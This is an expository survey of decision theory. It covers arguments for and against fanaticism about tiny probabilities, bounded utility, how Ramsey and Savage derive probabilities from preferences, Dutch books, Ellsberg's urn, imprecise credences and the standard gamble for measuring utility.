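If we ignore the galaxy, A is better because it gives a much higher chance of many more lives. If we include the galaxy, B guarantees a total of 100,000 lives, which has a utility of about 0.999001. A gives a 99.9% chance of slightly over a trillion lives, but its expected utility is below 0.999. An agent with bounded utility who counts every life therefore chooses B, no matter how many lives A added.

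In Wilkinson's own version, we choose between saving one life for certain and taking a one-in-a-million chance of saving an enormous number. Nobody knows exactly how much good and bad there was in ancient Egypt, so the total value of the world's history is uncertain whichever act we choose. We can then compare how likely each act is to bring that total up to any given level. Saving one life makes the difference only if the world would otherwise fall short by less than the value of one life. The gamble makes the difference in about one in a million of all the cases in which the world would otherwise fall short. If our uncertainty is spread widely enough, fewer than one in a million of those cases are shortfalls that small, so the gamble is more likely to bring the total up to that level.

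For some heavy-tailed distributions, which give very high and very low totals a substantial probability, this holds at every level. The gamble then stochastically dominates the alternative, so it is better. People who deny that the gamble would be better on its own must therefore say that their uncertainty about ancient Egypt makes it better.

Wilkinson extends the argument to the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know less. Suppose years of research could settle exactly how good life there was. If adding the same known amount of value to both options doesn't change their ranking, then whatever the historians discover, an opponent of fanaticism will deny that the gamble is better. But until the research is done, the opponent has to prefer the gamble. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

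Wilkinson also argues that multiplying the number of lives in both options by the same amount shouldn't change which option is better. An agent with the bounded utility function above prefers an even chance of saving three lives to saving one for certain, but prefers saving 1,000 for certain to an even chance of saving 3,000. Wilkinson thinks this reversal makes sense for apples or dollars but not for moral value, because every life counts the same. Opponents of fanaticism can avoid such reversals only by holding that, around some probability, a tiny difference in the odds outweighs any difference in the number of lives. Defenders of bounded utility can reasonably reply that each life can add the same value even if the agent cares more about avoiding a very bad total than about reaching an even better one.

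Russell objects that the principles behind these arguments count against fanaticism when we apply them generally. The galaxy example relies on separability, which conflicts with stochastic dominance, as we saw in the games with an extra coin. The argument for fanaticism would still work if we restricted separability to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, but it is hard to see why events in a distant galaxy should be irrelevant only for those lotteries.

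The argument from the Indus Valley relies on a principle that Russell calls negative reflection, which says that if, whatever the answer to some question, one option isn't better than another, then it isn't better overall. A fanatic violates this principle too. Fanaticism implies that there are gambles like the St Petersburg game, each better than any prize it can pay. When Lin went to swap her St Petersburg ticket for another with $100 added, the second ticket was better overall by stochastic dominance, but whatever it paid, she preferred her own unplayed ticket. So the argument's premises are inconsistent with its conclusion, fanaticism.

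Russell doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false. He also proves that weaker assumptions, including Savage's sure-thing principle, lead to fanaticism about either gains or losses. The general principles therefore count against fanaticism, even though restricted versions of them support it. The philosopher Kowalczyk, who defends fanaticism, has likewise shown that the premises of a related argument contradict each other once infinite lotteries are allowed.

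In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson replies by restricting separability to events that are statistically independent of the agent's options. The clash with stochastic dominance arose because a single coin affected several games, so a game elsewhere could double an agent's bet or hedge it. Events in ancient Egypt don't normally do either. The restricted principle still supports the argument for fanaticism and, as far as Wilkinson can tell, is consistent with stochastic dominance.

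This restriction is better motivated than Russell's finite one, but combined with stochastic dominance it implies almost all of expected value theory, and so rules out nearly all aversion to risk about moral value. Wilkinson also admits that he can't defend the principle by extending the sure-thing principle to infinitely many possibilities, since fanaticism conflicts with that extension. He looks for a weaker principle instead, noting that once the facts about Egypt are fixed, the agent is always comparing the same two options with the same amount of value added to each. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to care about the risk to the world's total value has little reason to accept even the restricted version.

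### The same chance for everyone

Tarsney thinks a different argument for fanaticism is stronger. Suppose 1,000 people are in danger, and we can either save one of them, chosen at random, or take a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving them all. Each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of survival either way. If only each individual's prospects matter, the two options are equally good, and a slightly larger prize would make the gamble better. The same reasoning works for a million people or a trillion. Tarsney's full argument uses people who might or might not come to exist, so that the number of people has no limit.

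Tarsney objects that it can be reasonable to care how people's fates are correlated. He imagines that a black hole will soon destroy the Earth and that humanity has the resources to build one of two escape ships. Each ship would work under only one of two equally likely theories of physics. The first theory implies that the universe is full of other civilisations, and the second that humanity is probably alone. Each person has the same prospects whichever ship is built, but Tarsney would build the one that works under the second theory, because some civilisation would then very likely survive whichever theory is true. That preference seems reasonable, and it shows why someone might prefer the certain rescue of one person to a remote chance of rescuing everyone.

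### Ignoring very small probabilities

In a letter of 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith have revived the idea. Monton argues that because we only live once, someone who cares how their life actually goes has reason to refuse fanatical gambles. A person who keeps accepting them will almost certainly die before one succeeds. Wilkinson grants that this argument has some force when people choose for their own good, but thinks it is weaker in ethics, where countless people make decisions and a policy of taking long shots could bring a gain overall.

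Smith argues that any practical rule must tolerate small errors, because people can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision. We may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, so on this view we may also ignore those with a probability below some small number ε. Wilkinson replies that this new rule would need a tolerance too, so by the same argument we could ignore probabilities below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all of them. Smith's preferred version also lets the threshold vary. If a lottery has finitely many outcomes, the threshold can be lower than the probability of the least likely one. The agent then ignores nothing and may still be a fanatic.

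A fixed threshold for ignoring small probabilities is hard to place. The naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000 in the eighteenth century. Wherever we set it, what we ignore also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. A one-in-two chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. If we listed them separately, we would have to ignore them all.

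Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring the extremes of a lottery instead of its individual outcomes. The agent sets aside the worst and best results, up to some small total probability at each end, and uses them only to break ties. The agent's choices then don't depend on how finely we divide the outcomes, and they can still obey stochastic dominance. But probabilities just on either side of the threshold are treated very differently. If the threshold is one in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize is still better than any sure good, while a 0.9 in 100,000 chance never is. Someone who objects to taking the second gamble is unlikely to accept the first.

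The repaired rule violates independence, and Petra Kosonen has shown that money pumps can exploit people who follow it. Suppose someone ignores chances below one in 1,000. A stranger will draw a ball that has a one-in-ten chance of being red. If it is red, the stranger will offer this person a one-in-500 chance of an enormous prize for $1,000. That chance is above the threshold, so the person will pay. Before the draw, however, the overall chance of winning is only one in 5,000, so the person ignores it and sees only a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000. They will therefore pay, say, $50 now to prevent the offer, although they could have kept the $50 by turning the offer down.

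The philosopher Frank Hong has also taken seriously the idea of ignoring small probabilities. People who support ignoring them must either accept some vulnerability of this kind or bind themselves in some way to earlier plans.

### Between fanaticism and its opposite

Tarsney argues that fanatical preferences are irrational because, like Lin's, they lead people to make choices that are certain to turn out worse than an alternative. In his example, one of two gambles always pays a better prize than the other. Whoever takes the better gamble sees the prize and can then swap it for a ticket to a third, independent gamble with the poorest prizes of all. A fanatic would swap, as Lin would. Because the fanatic foresees this, they take the poorer of the first two gambles, even though taking the better one and keeping the prize would have given them more in every case.

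A fanatic can reply that no theory should have to protect people from every such loss when there are infinitely many possibilities. Tarsney considers this the fanatic's best defence, and it is a fair one if the arguments for fanaticism are otherwise convincing. He doesn't find them convincing, so he takes the loss as a reason to reject fanaticism.

He also rejects the most complete form of anti-fanaticism. In real life, people rarely choose between certainty and a long shot. For example, a voter whose candidate already has a fair chance of winning can only increase that chance slightly. Someone who objects to fanaticism will probably want to say that a sure benefit is better than a tiny change in the probability of anything, even when that probability is already large.

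This leads to cycles. Suppose someone always prefers one extra happy day for certain to a one-in-1,000 increase in the chance of any prize. They will draw one of 1,000 tickets, each worth 1,000 happy days. We offer to add one day to every ticket and take 1,000 days from ticket 1. They accept, because the loss affects only one ticket in 1,000. We then make the same offer for ticket 2, and so on through all the tickets. By the end, each ticket has gained and lost 1,000 days, so the last arrangement is identical to the first, even though the person preferred each arrangement to the one before.

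With a threshold of one in a trillion, the cycle would have a trillion steps, so nobody could easily exploit it. Tarsney still considers cyclic preferences a serious drawback. The example also shows that bounded utility, which avoids cycles, doesn't answer all our objections to fanaticism. Suppose humanity will very probably have a future whose utility is close to the limit. Saving 1,000 lives would then add almost no utility in the most likely cases, so an agent with bounded utility may prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction to saving them.

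Tarsney himself allows people to have any bounded utility function that gives better outcomes higher utilities. He also allows gaps in their preferences, as long as their plans avoid options that are certain to be worse than others available. Someone with such gaps can keep choosing the higher expected value without deciding in advance where to stop. Someone with bounded utility can also behave much like a fanatic, because the bound can be as high as we like. Rationality alone may therefore not determine whether Pascal should give up his wallet. If his utility is bounded but rises steadily for the first few quintillion days, he should still give it up for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of two quadrillion days.

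### When most of the world's value is uncertain

Tarsney thinks people who accept different theories should often make the same choices in practice, because of the effect Wilkinson used in the example of ancient Egypt. If we value the welfare of everyone who ever lives equally, then nearly all the value in the world is beyond our influence, and we know very little about how much of it there is. With enough uncertainty of the right kind, an act with a higher expected value also stochastically dominates the alternatives. We should then choose that act under any theory that requires us to follow stochastic dominance, including theories with bounded utility and the repaired rule for ignoring small probabilities.

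Tarsney gives a rule of thumb for choosing between a sure benefit and a long shot. The long shot dominates if its probability exceeds the sure benefit divided by the spread of the background. The spread is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Suppose it is equivalent to a trillion human lives, mostly because we know so little about the number and welfare of past animals. Then a gamble on an astronomically good result is better than saving one life for certain if its chance of success is above about one in a trillion.

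The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that some public health programmes save a life for about $3,500. On Tarsney's figures, spending the same $3,500 on reducing the risk of human extinction has between a one in 700 trillion and a one in 300 billion chance of securing a vast future for humanity. These figures combine published estimates of what it would cost to reduce the risk with his own guess that humanity has at least a 1% chance of such a future if it survives this century. He thinks a careful analysis would probably favour spending the money on reducing the risk. But the estimates differ by a factor of more than 2,000 and fall on both sides of one in a trillion, so the case that the theories agree about this choice is weak. It is stronger for decisions such as whether to vote, where the probabilities are much larger.

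The agreement also depends on counting the welfare of strangers and animals equally, wherever and whenever they live. Pascal is thinking about his own happy days, and he is far less uncertain about those. Even for someone impartial, the agreement ends when the probabilities become small enough. For example, a person without symptoms might be carrying a new disease that could wipe out humanity. Expected value theory might require that person to avoid restaurants and wear full protective equipment to work every day. The chance is probably too small for stochastic dominance to require these precautions, so someone with bounded utility may still go out to dinner.

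## Where do the probabilities come from?

The walker's 0.6 chance of rain, like Tarsney's odds of preventing extinction, was somebody's judgment. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided the question by considering only lotteries with known chances, such as raffles. In most choices, the chances aren't known. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have good weather statistics, but still has to judge how far to trust them and whether they apply today.

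Ramsey and Savage tried to infer how likely an agent thinks events are from the agent's preferences. If someone would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails, they presumably think heads is more likely. Working out the probability they give to heads is harder, because a preference between gambles depends on both beliefs and desires. For example, a traveller who chooses a trip to Rome over a ticket to Paris that is valid only if a rail strike ends may doubt that the strike will end, or may like Rome nearly as much as Paris.

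### Ramsey's method

Ramsey separated beliefs from desires by measuring desires first, using a proposition the agent doesn't care about. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests the proposition that the number of stars is even, which we can call N. Suppose we offer the traveller two gambles. The first gives her Paris if N is true and the remote village if N is false. The second swaps these outcomes. If Paris has a utility of 1, the village has a utility of 0, and her credence (degree of belief) in N is c, the gambles have expected utilities of c and 1 − c. If she is indifferent between them, c must be one half.

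N now works like a fair coin. If she is indifferent between a weekend in Lyon and "Paris if N, otherwise the village", Lyon has a utility of 0.5. If she is indifferent between a campsite and "Lyon if N, otherwise the village", the campsite has a utility of 0.25. The method can also assign utilities above Paris's 1. If she is indifferent between "the village if N, otherwise a safari" and "Lyon if N, otherwise Paris", the safari has a utility of 1.5, because ½ × 0 + ½ × 1.5 = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1.

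With the utilities in hand, we can measure any other belief. Suppose repeated halving puts Rome at about 0.7, and she is indifferent between Rome and a ticket that gives her Paris if the strike ends and Lyon if it doesn't. Writing s for her credence that the strike will end,

0.7 = s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0.5

so s is 0.4. In general, if she is indifferent between a and the gamble "b if X, otherwise c", then

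credence in X = [U(a) − U(c)] / [U(b) − U(c)]

The method assumes that she maximises expected utility and works backwards from her choices. Ramsey knew that this assumption was only roughly true of people, but thought it accurate enough for measurement, like Newtonian mechanics.

There may also be no propositions like N. Ramsey sometimes took outcomes to be complete ways the world could go, and each of these already settles whether the number of stars is even. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, reviews this and other reasons for doubt, and proves theorems in Ramsey's style that don't need such propositions.

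The offers can also change the beliefs they are supposed to measure. Ramsey imagined persuading the subject that the experimenter had "the power of the Almighty". Richard Jeffrey pointed out that anyone persuaded of that would have changed many of their other beliefs too. The philosopher Richard Bradley suggests asking people to choose as if the options were real, which should help in the case of the traveller's holidays.

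Ramsey's conditions on preference are also too strong to be requirements of rationality. For instance, they require a person to value some prize exactly halfway between two others, but someone who values no prize that way isn't irrational.

### Savage's theorem

Savage defined belief in terms of preferences among acts. Under his definition, a person thinks rain more likely than snow if they would rather stake a good prize on rain. Comparisons with coin tosses then supply the numbers. Four tosses of a fair coin have 16 equally likely outcomes. If the person would rather stake the prize on rain than on any nine of these outcomes, but would rather stake it on ten of them than on rain, their probability of rain is between 9/16 and 10/16. Ten tosses would narrow that range to about a thousandth.

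Savage's axioms ensure that this always works. For acts with finitely many outcomes there are six:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| P1, ordering | Preferences among acts are complete and transitive |
| P2, sure-thing principle | If two acts have the same results outside some event, only their results within it affect the choice |
| P3, state neutrality | Learning which state holds doesn't change the ranking of outcomes |
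| P4 | Which of two events the agent would rather stake a prize on doesn't depend on the prize |
| P5 | The agent isn't indifferent between all acts |
| P6 | If one act is better than another, we can divide the states into finitely many events so unlikely that changing either act's result in any one of them doesn't reverse the preference |

Savage proved that an agent whose preferences among acts satisfy his axioms ranks those acts by expected utility. The preferences determine exactly one probability function, and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

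This requires strong assumptions. Allais's critics and defenders argued over P2, but one of the strongest, which isn't in the table, is that the agent must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including impossible ones. Suppose someone is choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend, and likes lemonade better in hot weather. P3 requires that an outcome's value not depend on the state, so the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather" rather than just "lemonade". But then the agent must also rank an act that results in "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. Describing outcomes more fully makes P3 more plausible, but it also creates more of these absurd acts.

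The sure-thing principle also requires that the agent's choice not affect how likely the states are. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't use "I live to 80" as a state, because quitting makes it more likely. Savage would need a state such as how the smoker's body responds to tobacco. But to pick suitable states, we must already know which ones the smoker considers independent of the choice, when the smoker's beliefs are what we are trying to find out.

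### Bets that lose whatever happens

The Dutch book argument is a more direct attempt to show that credences should obey the laws of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers individually fair but that together guarantee the agent a loss. Suppose someone's credence in rain is 0.6 and their credence in no rain is 0.5. They consider $0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and $0.50 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If a bookie sells them both tickets at those prices, they pay $1.10 and collect $1 whether or not it rains, so they are certain to lose $0.10.

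| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain, bought for $0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Ticket on no rain, bought for $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

If the two credences added up to 0.9, the bookie would buy both tickets from the person for $0.90 and collect $1. The person avoids a sure loss only if the credences add up to one. A similar trick works on someone who would buy or sell a ticket on each of two election candidates for $0.30, but a ticket on "one or the other" for $0.70. The bookie buys the two separate tickets, sells the joint one, and keeps ten cents.

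Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, lists the obvious ways to avoid a guaranteed loss from inconsistent betting prices. People can refuse to name prices at which they would both buy and sell, or foresee the whole series of bets and decline it. There may be no bookies around. There could even be a friendly trader who takes the opposite side of every bet from the bookie, so that the same prices would guarantee a profit.

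Defenders usually answer that the loss only illustrates an inconsistency. The two rain tickets together are certain to pay $1, but our bettor values them at $1.10. That seems to merit criticism whether or not anyone exploits it. This reply depends on the assumption that two bets that are fair separately are also fair together, which someone who cares about risk may deny. Carlsmith's main worry is that the argument uses the price of a ticket as a measure of belief, which makes sense if people maximise expected utility and value small sums equally. So the argument can't be the first step in persuading someone to maximise expected utility.

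Other arguments for probabilities don't rely on bets. The physicist Richard Cox started with numerical degrees of plausibility and set conditions on how they fit together. The plausibility of "B and C" must depend only on how plausible B is and how plausible C would be given B, and the plausibility of "not B" must depend only on that of B. With a few more conditions, the numbers must be probabilities, though possibly on a different scale. Carlsmith reports that some published versions of the theorem have gaps. James Joyce argues instead that credences should be probabilities because this makes them more accurate.

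### Wald's farm

In 1947 the statistician Abraham Wald published a result that connects probabilities with waste, now known as the complete class theorem. Carlsmith illustrates it with a farmer who cares only about apples and doesn't know which of two worlds the farm is in:

| | Normal world | Weird world |
|---|---|---|
| Plant apples | 10 apples | 0 apples |
| Plant carrots | 0 apples | 5 apples |
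| Do nothing | 0 apples | 0 apples |

The farmer can also choose at random. Tossing a coin to decide whether to plant apples or carrots gives an average of 5 apples in the normal world and 2.5 in the weird one. A policy is wasteful if another policy does better in some world and no worse in any. Doing nothing is wasteful, and so is tossing a coin to decide whether to plant.

With finitely many worlds, observations and actions, the theorem implies that a policy avoids waste exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every world a chance above zero. One direction is easy. If a policy is wasteful, the better alternative has a higher expected utility whatever those probabilities are. For the other direction, plot each policy as a point, with its apples in the normal world along one axis and its apples in the weird world along the other. The policies that avoid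 waste lie on the line from (10, 0) to (0, 5), where

normal apples + 2 × weird apples = 10

Every other policy lies below this line. Dividing the weights of 1 and 2 by their sum gives probabilities of 1/3 for the normal world and 2/3 for the weird one. Every policy on the line then has an expected utility of 10/3, and no policy has a higher one. With more worlds, the line becomes a plane, and the probabilities still come from its slope.

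The theorem assumes a lot about preferences. It assumes that the farmer has a utility for every result, and so can already compare any two results. It also assumes that the value of a random policy in each world is its average utility there. Anyone who rejects averaging utilities when the chances are known will reject this second assumption too.

The theorem also doesn't require farmers to act on the probabilities they actually have. A farmer who is 99% sure of the normal world should expect 9.9 apples from planting apples and 0.05 from planting carrots. Yet planting carrots isn't wasteful, because nothing else does as well in the weird world. If we allow enough strange worlds, almost no action is wasteful. Carlsmith, who credits the researcher Katja Grace with this kind of example, imagines a world where gods lavishly reward anyone who stabs a pencil into their own eye. If we include that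 world, the stabbing isn't wasteful either.

### The same choices, different beliefs

Savage's definition infers people's beliefs from their preferences, which can give the wrong answer when the value of a prize depends on the state. In Carlsmith's example, someone who fears that their sandwich was poisoned may still prefer getting an ice cream if the sandwich was safe to getting one if it was poisoned, because they expect to enjoy the ice cream more if they live. By Savage's definition, this preference would mean that they think the sandwich was probably safe.

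The umbrella decision shows how serious the problem is. The first row below repeats the original numbers. In the second row, the walker cares twice as much about every outcome in the rain and thinks rain is less likely.

| | Chance of rain | Take umbrella: rain / no rain | Leave umbrella: rain / no rain | Expected utility: take / leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 5 / 5 | 0 / 10 | 5 / 4 |
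| Rain utilities doubled | 3/7 (about 0.43) | 10 / 5 | 0 / 10 | 7.14 / 5.71 |

To get the second row, we double the utilities in the rain and halve the probability of rain from 0.6 to 0.3, which leaves their products unchanged. The probabilities, 0.3 and 0.4, now add up to 0.7, so we divide both by 0.7 to make them add up to 1. This multiplies the expected utility of every possible act by the same amount, about 1.43, so we couldn't tell from any choice between acts which description is right. With other multipliers, we could give rain any probability between zero and one.

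Savage's probability is unique only if we assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state. State neutrality doesn't guarantee this, because it only requires the walker to rank the outcomes in the same order whether or not it rains, and doubling the utilities in the rain keeps that order. The assumption is a convention for inferring beliefs from choices, and if the walker cares more about the outcomes when it rains, we will infer the wrong beliefs.

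Jeffrey's theory avoids the absurd acts that Savage's requires, such as one that yields "lemonade in hot weather" even when it is cold. It treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. But under Ethan Bolker's theorem for this theory, more than one probability function usually fits the same preferences, and two of these functions may even differ on which of two propositions is more likely.

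Economists who trust only choices as evidence dislike this, but Joyce thinks reasonable conditions on preference shouldn't be enough to fix a person's beliefs. To get a unique answer, one can add conditions on belief itself or, as Bradley proved, extend the preferences to include conditional propositions. In practice, we can use other evidence of the walker's beliefs, such as what they say about the weather and which forecast they read. The problem is also mild in many ordinary cases. Carlsmith suggests checking whether a prize such as $10,000 would matter more in one state than in the other, and often it wouldn't.

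### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that seem to conflict with having any precise probabilities at all. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays $100 on the colours marked:

| Bet | Red (30) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | nothing | nothing |
| II | nothing | $100 | nothing |
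| III | $100 | nothing | $100 |
| IV | nothing | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer I to II, because they know that 30 of the 90 balls are red. They also prefer IV to III, because they know that 60 of the balls are black or yellow. If they are maximising expected utility, the first preference means that they give black a probability below 1/3. The second means that they think black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, so they give black a probability above 1/3. There are only two prizes, so no utility curve for money can reconcile the two preferences. The preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, since yellow pays the same under I and II, and the same under III and IV.

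One response is that these people have made a mistake. Another is that their evidence doesn't justify a precise probability for black. Isaac Levi, Joyce and others represent such a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, which here give black probabilities from 0 to 2/3. Choosing then requires a rule for cases where the functions rank the bets differently. The worst-case rule, for which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989, is to choose the bet whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. If each dollar adds the same utility, the lowest figures are $33 for I, $0 for II, $33 for III and $67 for IV, so the rule gives the usual choices of I over II and IV over III. Using the midpoint of the range for black, 1/3, doesn't give those choices, because the person would be indifferent both times.

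The worst-case rule shares a drawback with Buchak's theory: people who follow it will sometimes pay to avoid information. Suppose someone must choose between III and IV, and could first hear whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets pay. If it isn't, they will choose red over black, because the chance of red is at least 1/3 and the chance of black could be zero. Hearing the news therefore amounts to choosing III, whose lowest expected payoff is $33. Without the news they would choose IV, whose lowest expected payoff is $67, so they would pay up to $33 not to be told.

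### Two bets on rain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no acceptable rule of this kind exists, and that perfectly rational people therefore have precise credences. His opponents say that even a mind with unlimited powers of calculation should sometimes lack a precise credence. If it saw a stranger pull a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, they think it would be wrong to conclude from that evidence that the next object was 54% likely to be toothpaste.

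Suppose someone who values every dollar equally gives rain a probability range of 10% to 80%. They know they will get two offers, one right after the other, and will learn nothing in between.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 |

It would be foolish to refuse both bets, since taking both guarantees $5. Nobody with a precise credence would refuse both, because bet A has a positive expected value if the chance of rain is below 60%, and bet B does if it is above 40%, so at least one is always worth taking. But many rules for sets of probabilities allow an act if it is best on some probability in the set. Under such a rule, the person may refuse A because refusing is best if the chance of rain is 80%, and then refuse B because refusing is best if the chance is 10%. Levi accepted that a person may refuse both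 bets in this way.

Elga considers several ways to forbid the double refusal. The midpoint rule forbids it, but if the evidence is too vague to justify a credence of exactly 45%, it is hard to see how that evidence could justify paying exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. Another proposal is that refusing A narrows the person's range to between 60% and 80%. By that reasoning, putting on a raincoat should make someone more confident of rain, though they have learned nothing about the weather.

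A third proposal is that someone who refuses A should plan to accept B and keep to the plan. Elga objects that a person who cares only about money faces the same choice about B whether or not they were offered A earlier, so what is rationally required of them must be the same in both cases. This objection relies on the separability assumption again, which is less compelling here than it was for the dean's professor, because someone with a wide range of probabilities has no settled preference about B. Thornley's policy of never taking less than one has turned down would rule out refusing B after refusing A, since that would leave them with nothing after they had turned down a sure $5.

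Elga concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the argument fails against the worst-case rule. Mahtani (2016) works through the reasoning in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. If the person had accepted A, they would compare the sure $5 from holding both bets with A alone, which is worth −$5 at worst, and so would accept B. If they had refused A, they would compare nothing with B alone, which is worth −$7.50 at worst, and so would refuse B. Looking ahead, they see that accepting A leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so they accept both bets. Elga replies that the rule makes people pay to avoid information, as in the urn case.

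That answer applies to only one rule, and there are others. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, offers another rule that handles the two bets, but also presents a more elaborate puzzle that is harder for such rules to avoid. Mahtani raises a more general objection. The replies depend on people predicting how they will respond to the second bet, and she argues that someone with an imprecise credence will bet too unstably to make such predictions. She thinks there may be an answer, but one with drawbacks.

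So Elga has shown that anyone who gives up precise credences must also give up separability, the value of free information or the sure $5. He hasn't shown that credences must be precise.

### Partly rational preferences

Preferences based on sets of probabilities can violate either completeness or transitivity, depending on the decision rule. Under Truman Bewley's unanimity rule, one act is at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high on every probability in the set. The resulting ranking is transitive but incomplete. With the range above, Bet A's expected value runs from −$5 to $12.50, so the rule can't rank it against doing nothing.

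Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied the opposite rule, which needs only one probability in the set to favour an act. This rule is complete but not transitive. For example, doing nothing is at least as good as Bet A using the 80%, and Bet A is at least as good as a sure dollar using the 10%, but doing nothing is not as good as a sure dollar.

In *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) study the cases in between. In economics, ambiguity means that the true probabilities are unknown or don't exist. Nakamura and Yanagita's model resembles a person with several advisers, each of whom has a set of probability assignments. The person can apply two tests to an act. It passes the first if at least one adviser finds it at least as good as the alternative under every assignment in their set. It passes the second if every adviser finds it at least as good under at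 least one assignment in their set. The researchers prove that, within this family, preferences are complete exactly when we can describe them as accepting any act that passes either test. Requiring an act to pass both tests corresponds to a weak form of transitivity, which forbids only reversals like the one with the dollar, where an uncertain act links two certain ones. Preferences with both properties correspond to averaging the act's advantage on the two tests.

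This explains more exactly what each axiom contributes. Completeness makes a person readier to reach a verdict, and transitivity makes them more cautious about it. This explanation doesn't settle whether someone with as little evidence as in the toothpaste case should reach a verdict at all.

### Choosing a starting point

Even if rational credences are precise and obey the laws of probability, those laws don't determine which credences someone should have before the evidence comes in. Someone who starts out 99% sure that the next object in the bag is toothpaste is as consistent as someone who starts out 1% sure. This starting probability is called a prior, and choices can depend heavily on it, as they did for the planner who had to guess the lowest possible risk of extinction.

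Subjectivists hold that any consistent prior is permissible, and that evidence tends to bring people's probabilities closer together. Suppose a coin either is fair or lands heads 83% of the time, and one person starts 90% sure that it is biased and another 10% sure. They watch 20 tosses, 17 of which land heads. That result is about 217 times as likely with the biased coin as with the fair one. Bayes's theorem therefore multiplies each person's odds that the coin is biased by 217, which makes the first person more than 99.9% sure of the bias and the second 96% sure.

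People's agreement about a coin's bias depends on their having plenty of evidence and interpreting it the same way. Someone who gave the actual bias a probability of zero would never change their mind, and for one-off questions, such as whether there will be a nuclear attack this century, there is no long series of similar events to observe. Pure subjectivism also allows someone to be confident, without any evidence, that the gods reward stabbing oneself with a pencil.

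The rival view is that credences should fit the evidence as well as be consistent with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that expected utility can be calculated with the probabilities that the evidence warrants instead of the agent's own. Those probabilities are sometimes clear. Elga mentions a coin that has landed heads in 83% of thousands of tosses, with no pattern, and the question of whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. Anyone whose credence is far from 83% for heads or 50% for an even number has made a mistake, though their credences may still be consistent.

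It is much less clear that the evidence always picks out a single prior. In Ellsberg's urn, nothing favours black over yellow, but two people can treat the colours alike and still have different priors. One might treat every possible number of black balls, from 0 to 60, as equally likely. The other might treat each of the 60 balls as equally likely to be black or yellow, independently of the rest. Both give black a probability of 1/3 on the first draw. If the first ball is black and goes back into the urn, the first person's probability of black on the next draw rises to about 45%, and the second person's only to about 34%. A ticket that costs $40 and pays $100 if the second ball is black is then worth buying for the first person but not for the second. Elga's view allows for this, since he requires each person's credences to be precise but doesn't require everyone with the same evidence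 to share them.

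## How are utilities measured from a person's preferences?

The only way to measure how much the traveller wants to see Rome is to ask her or watch what she chooses, because there are no records of it like the weather records that help people estimate the chance of rain. The usual method, which health researchers call the standard gamble, is an interview based on the theorem's construction with Paris and the village.

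### The standard gamble

An interviewer adjusts the chances in a lottery between the best and worst outcomes until the person finds the lottery as good as the outcome being measured. The chance of the best outcome is then the measured outcome's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* gives a medical example, in which a patient can either stay in poor health or take a gamble between full health and death. If the patient finds the two options equally good when the chance of full health is 80%, their present health has a utility of 0.8.

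Russell and Song use the same method to put a price on a small risk of death. Suppose someone is indifferent between paying $50 and facing a one-in-a-million chance of instant death. If carrying on as normal has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, paying the $50 has a utility of 0.999999. A million people with the same attitude would together pay $50 million to prevent one death on average. It doesn't follow that any of them would die for $50 million, or that they would pay $5 million to avoid a one-in-ten risk, since few people have $5 million. The price also depends on how well people grasp such small chances. If people would pay the same $50 to avoid a one-in-ten-million risk, the price per death prevented would be $500 million, ten times as high.

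For money, interviewers often fix the chance and vary the sure amount instead. The sum that a person finds exactly as good as a lottery is the lottery's certainty equivalent. Suppose someone finds $4,000 exactly as good as a coin toss for $10,000 or nothing. If nothing has a utility of 0 and $10,000 has a utility of 1, then $4,000 has a utility of 0.5. Questions about other coin tosses fill in the rest of the utility curve. If $1,700 is as good as a toss for $4,000 or nothing, $1,700 has a utility of 0.25. The first toss is worth $5,000 on average, so this person would give up $1,000 of expected value to avoid the risk. Russell and Song call that difference the insurance premium.

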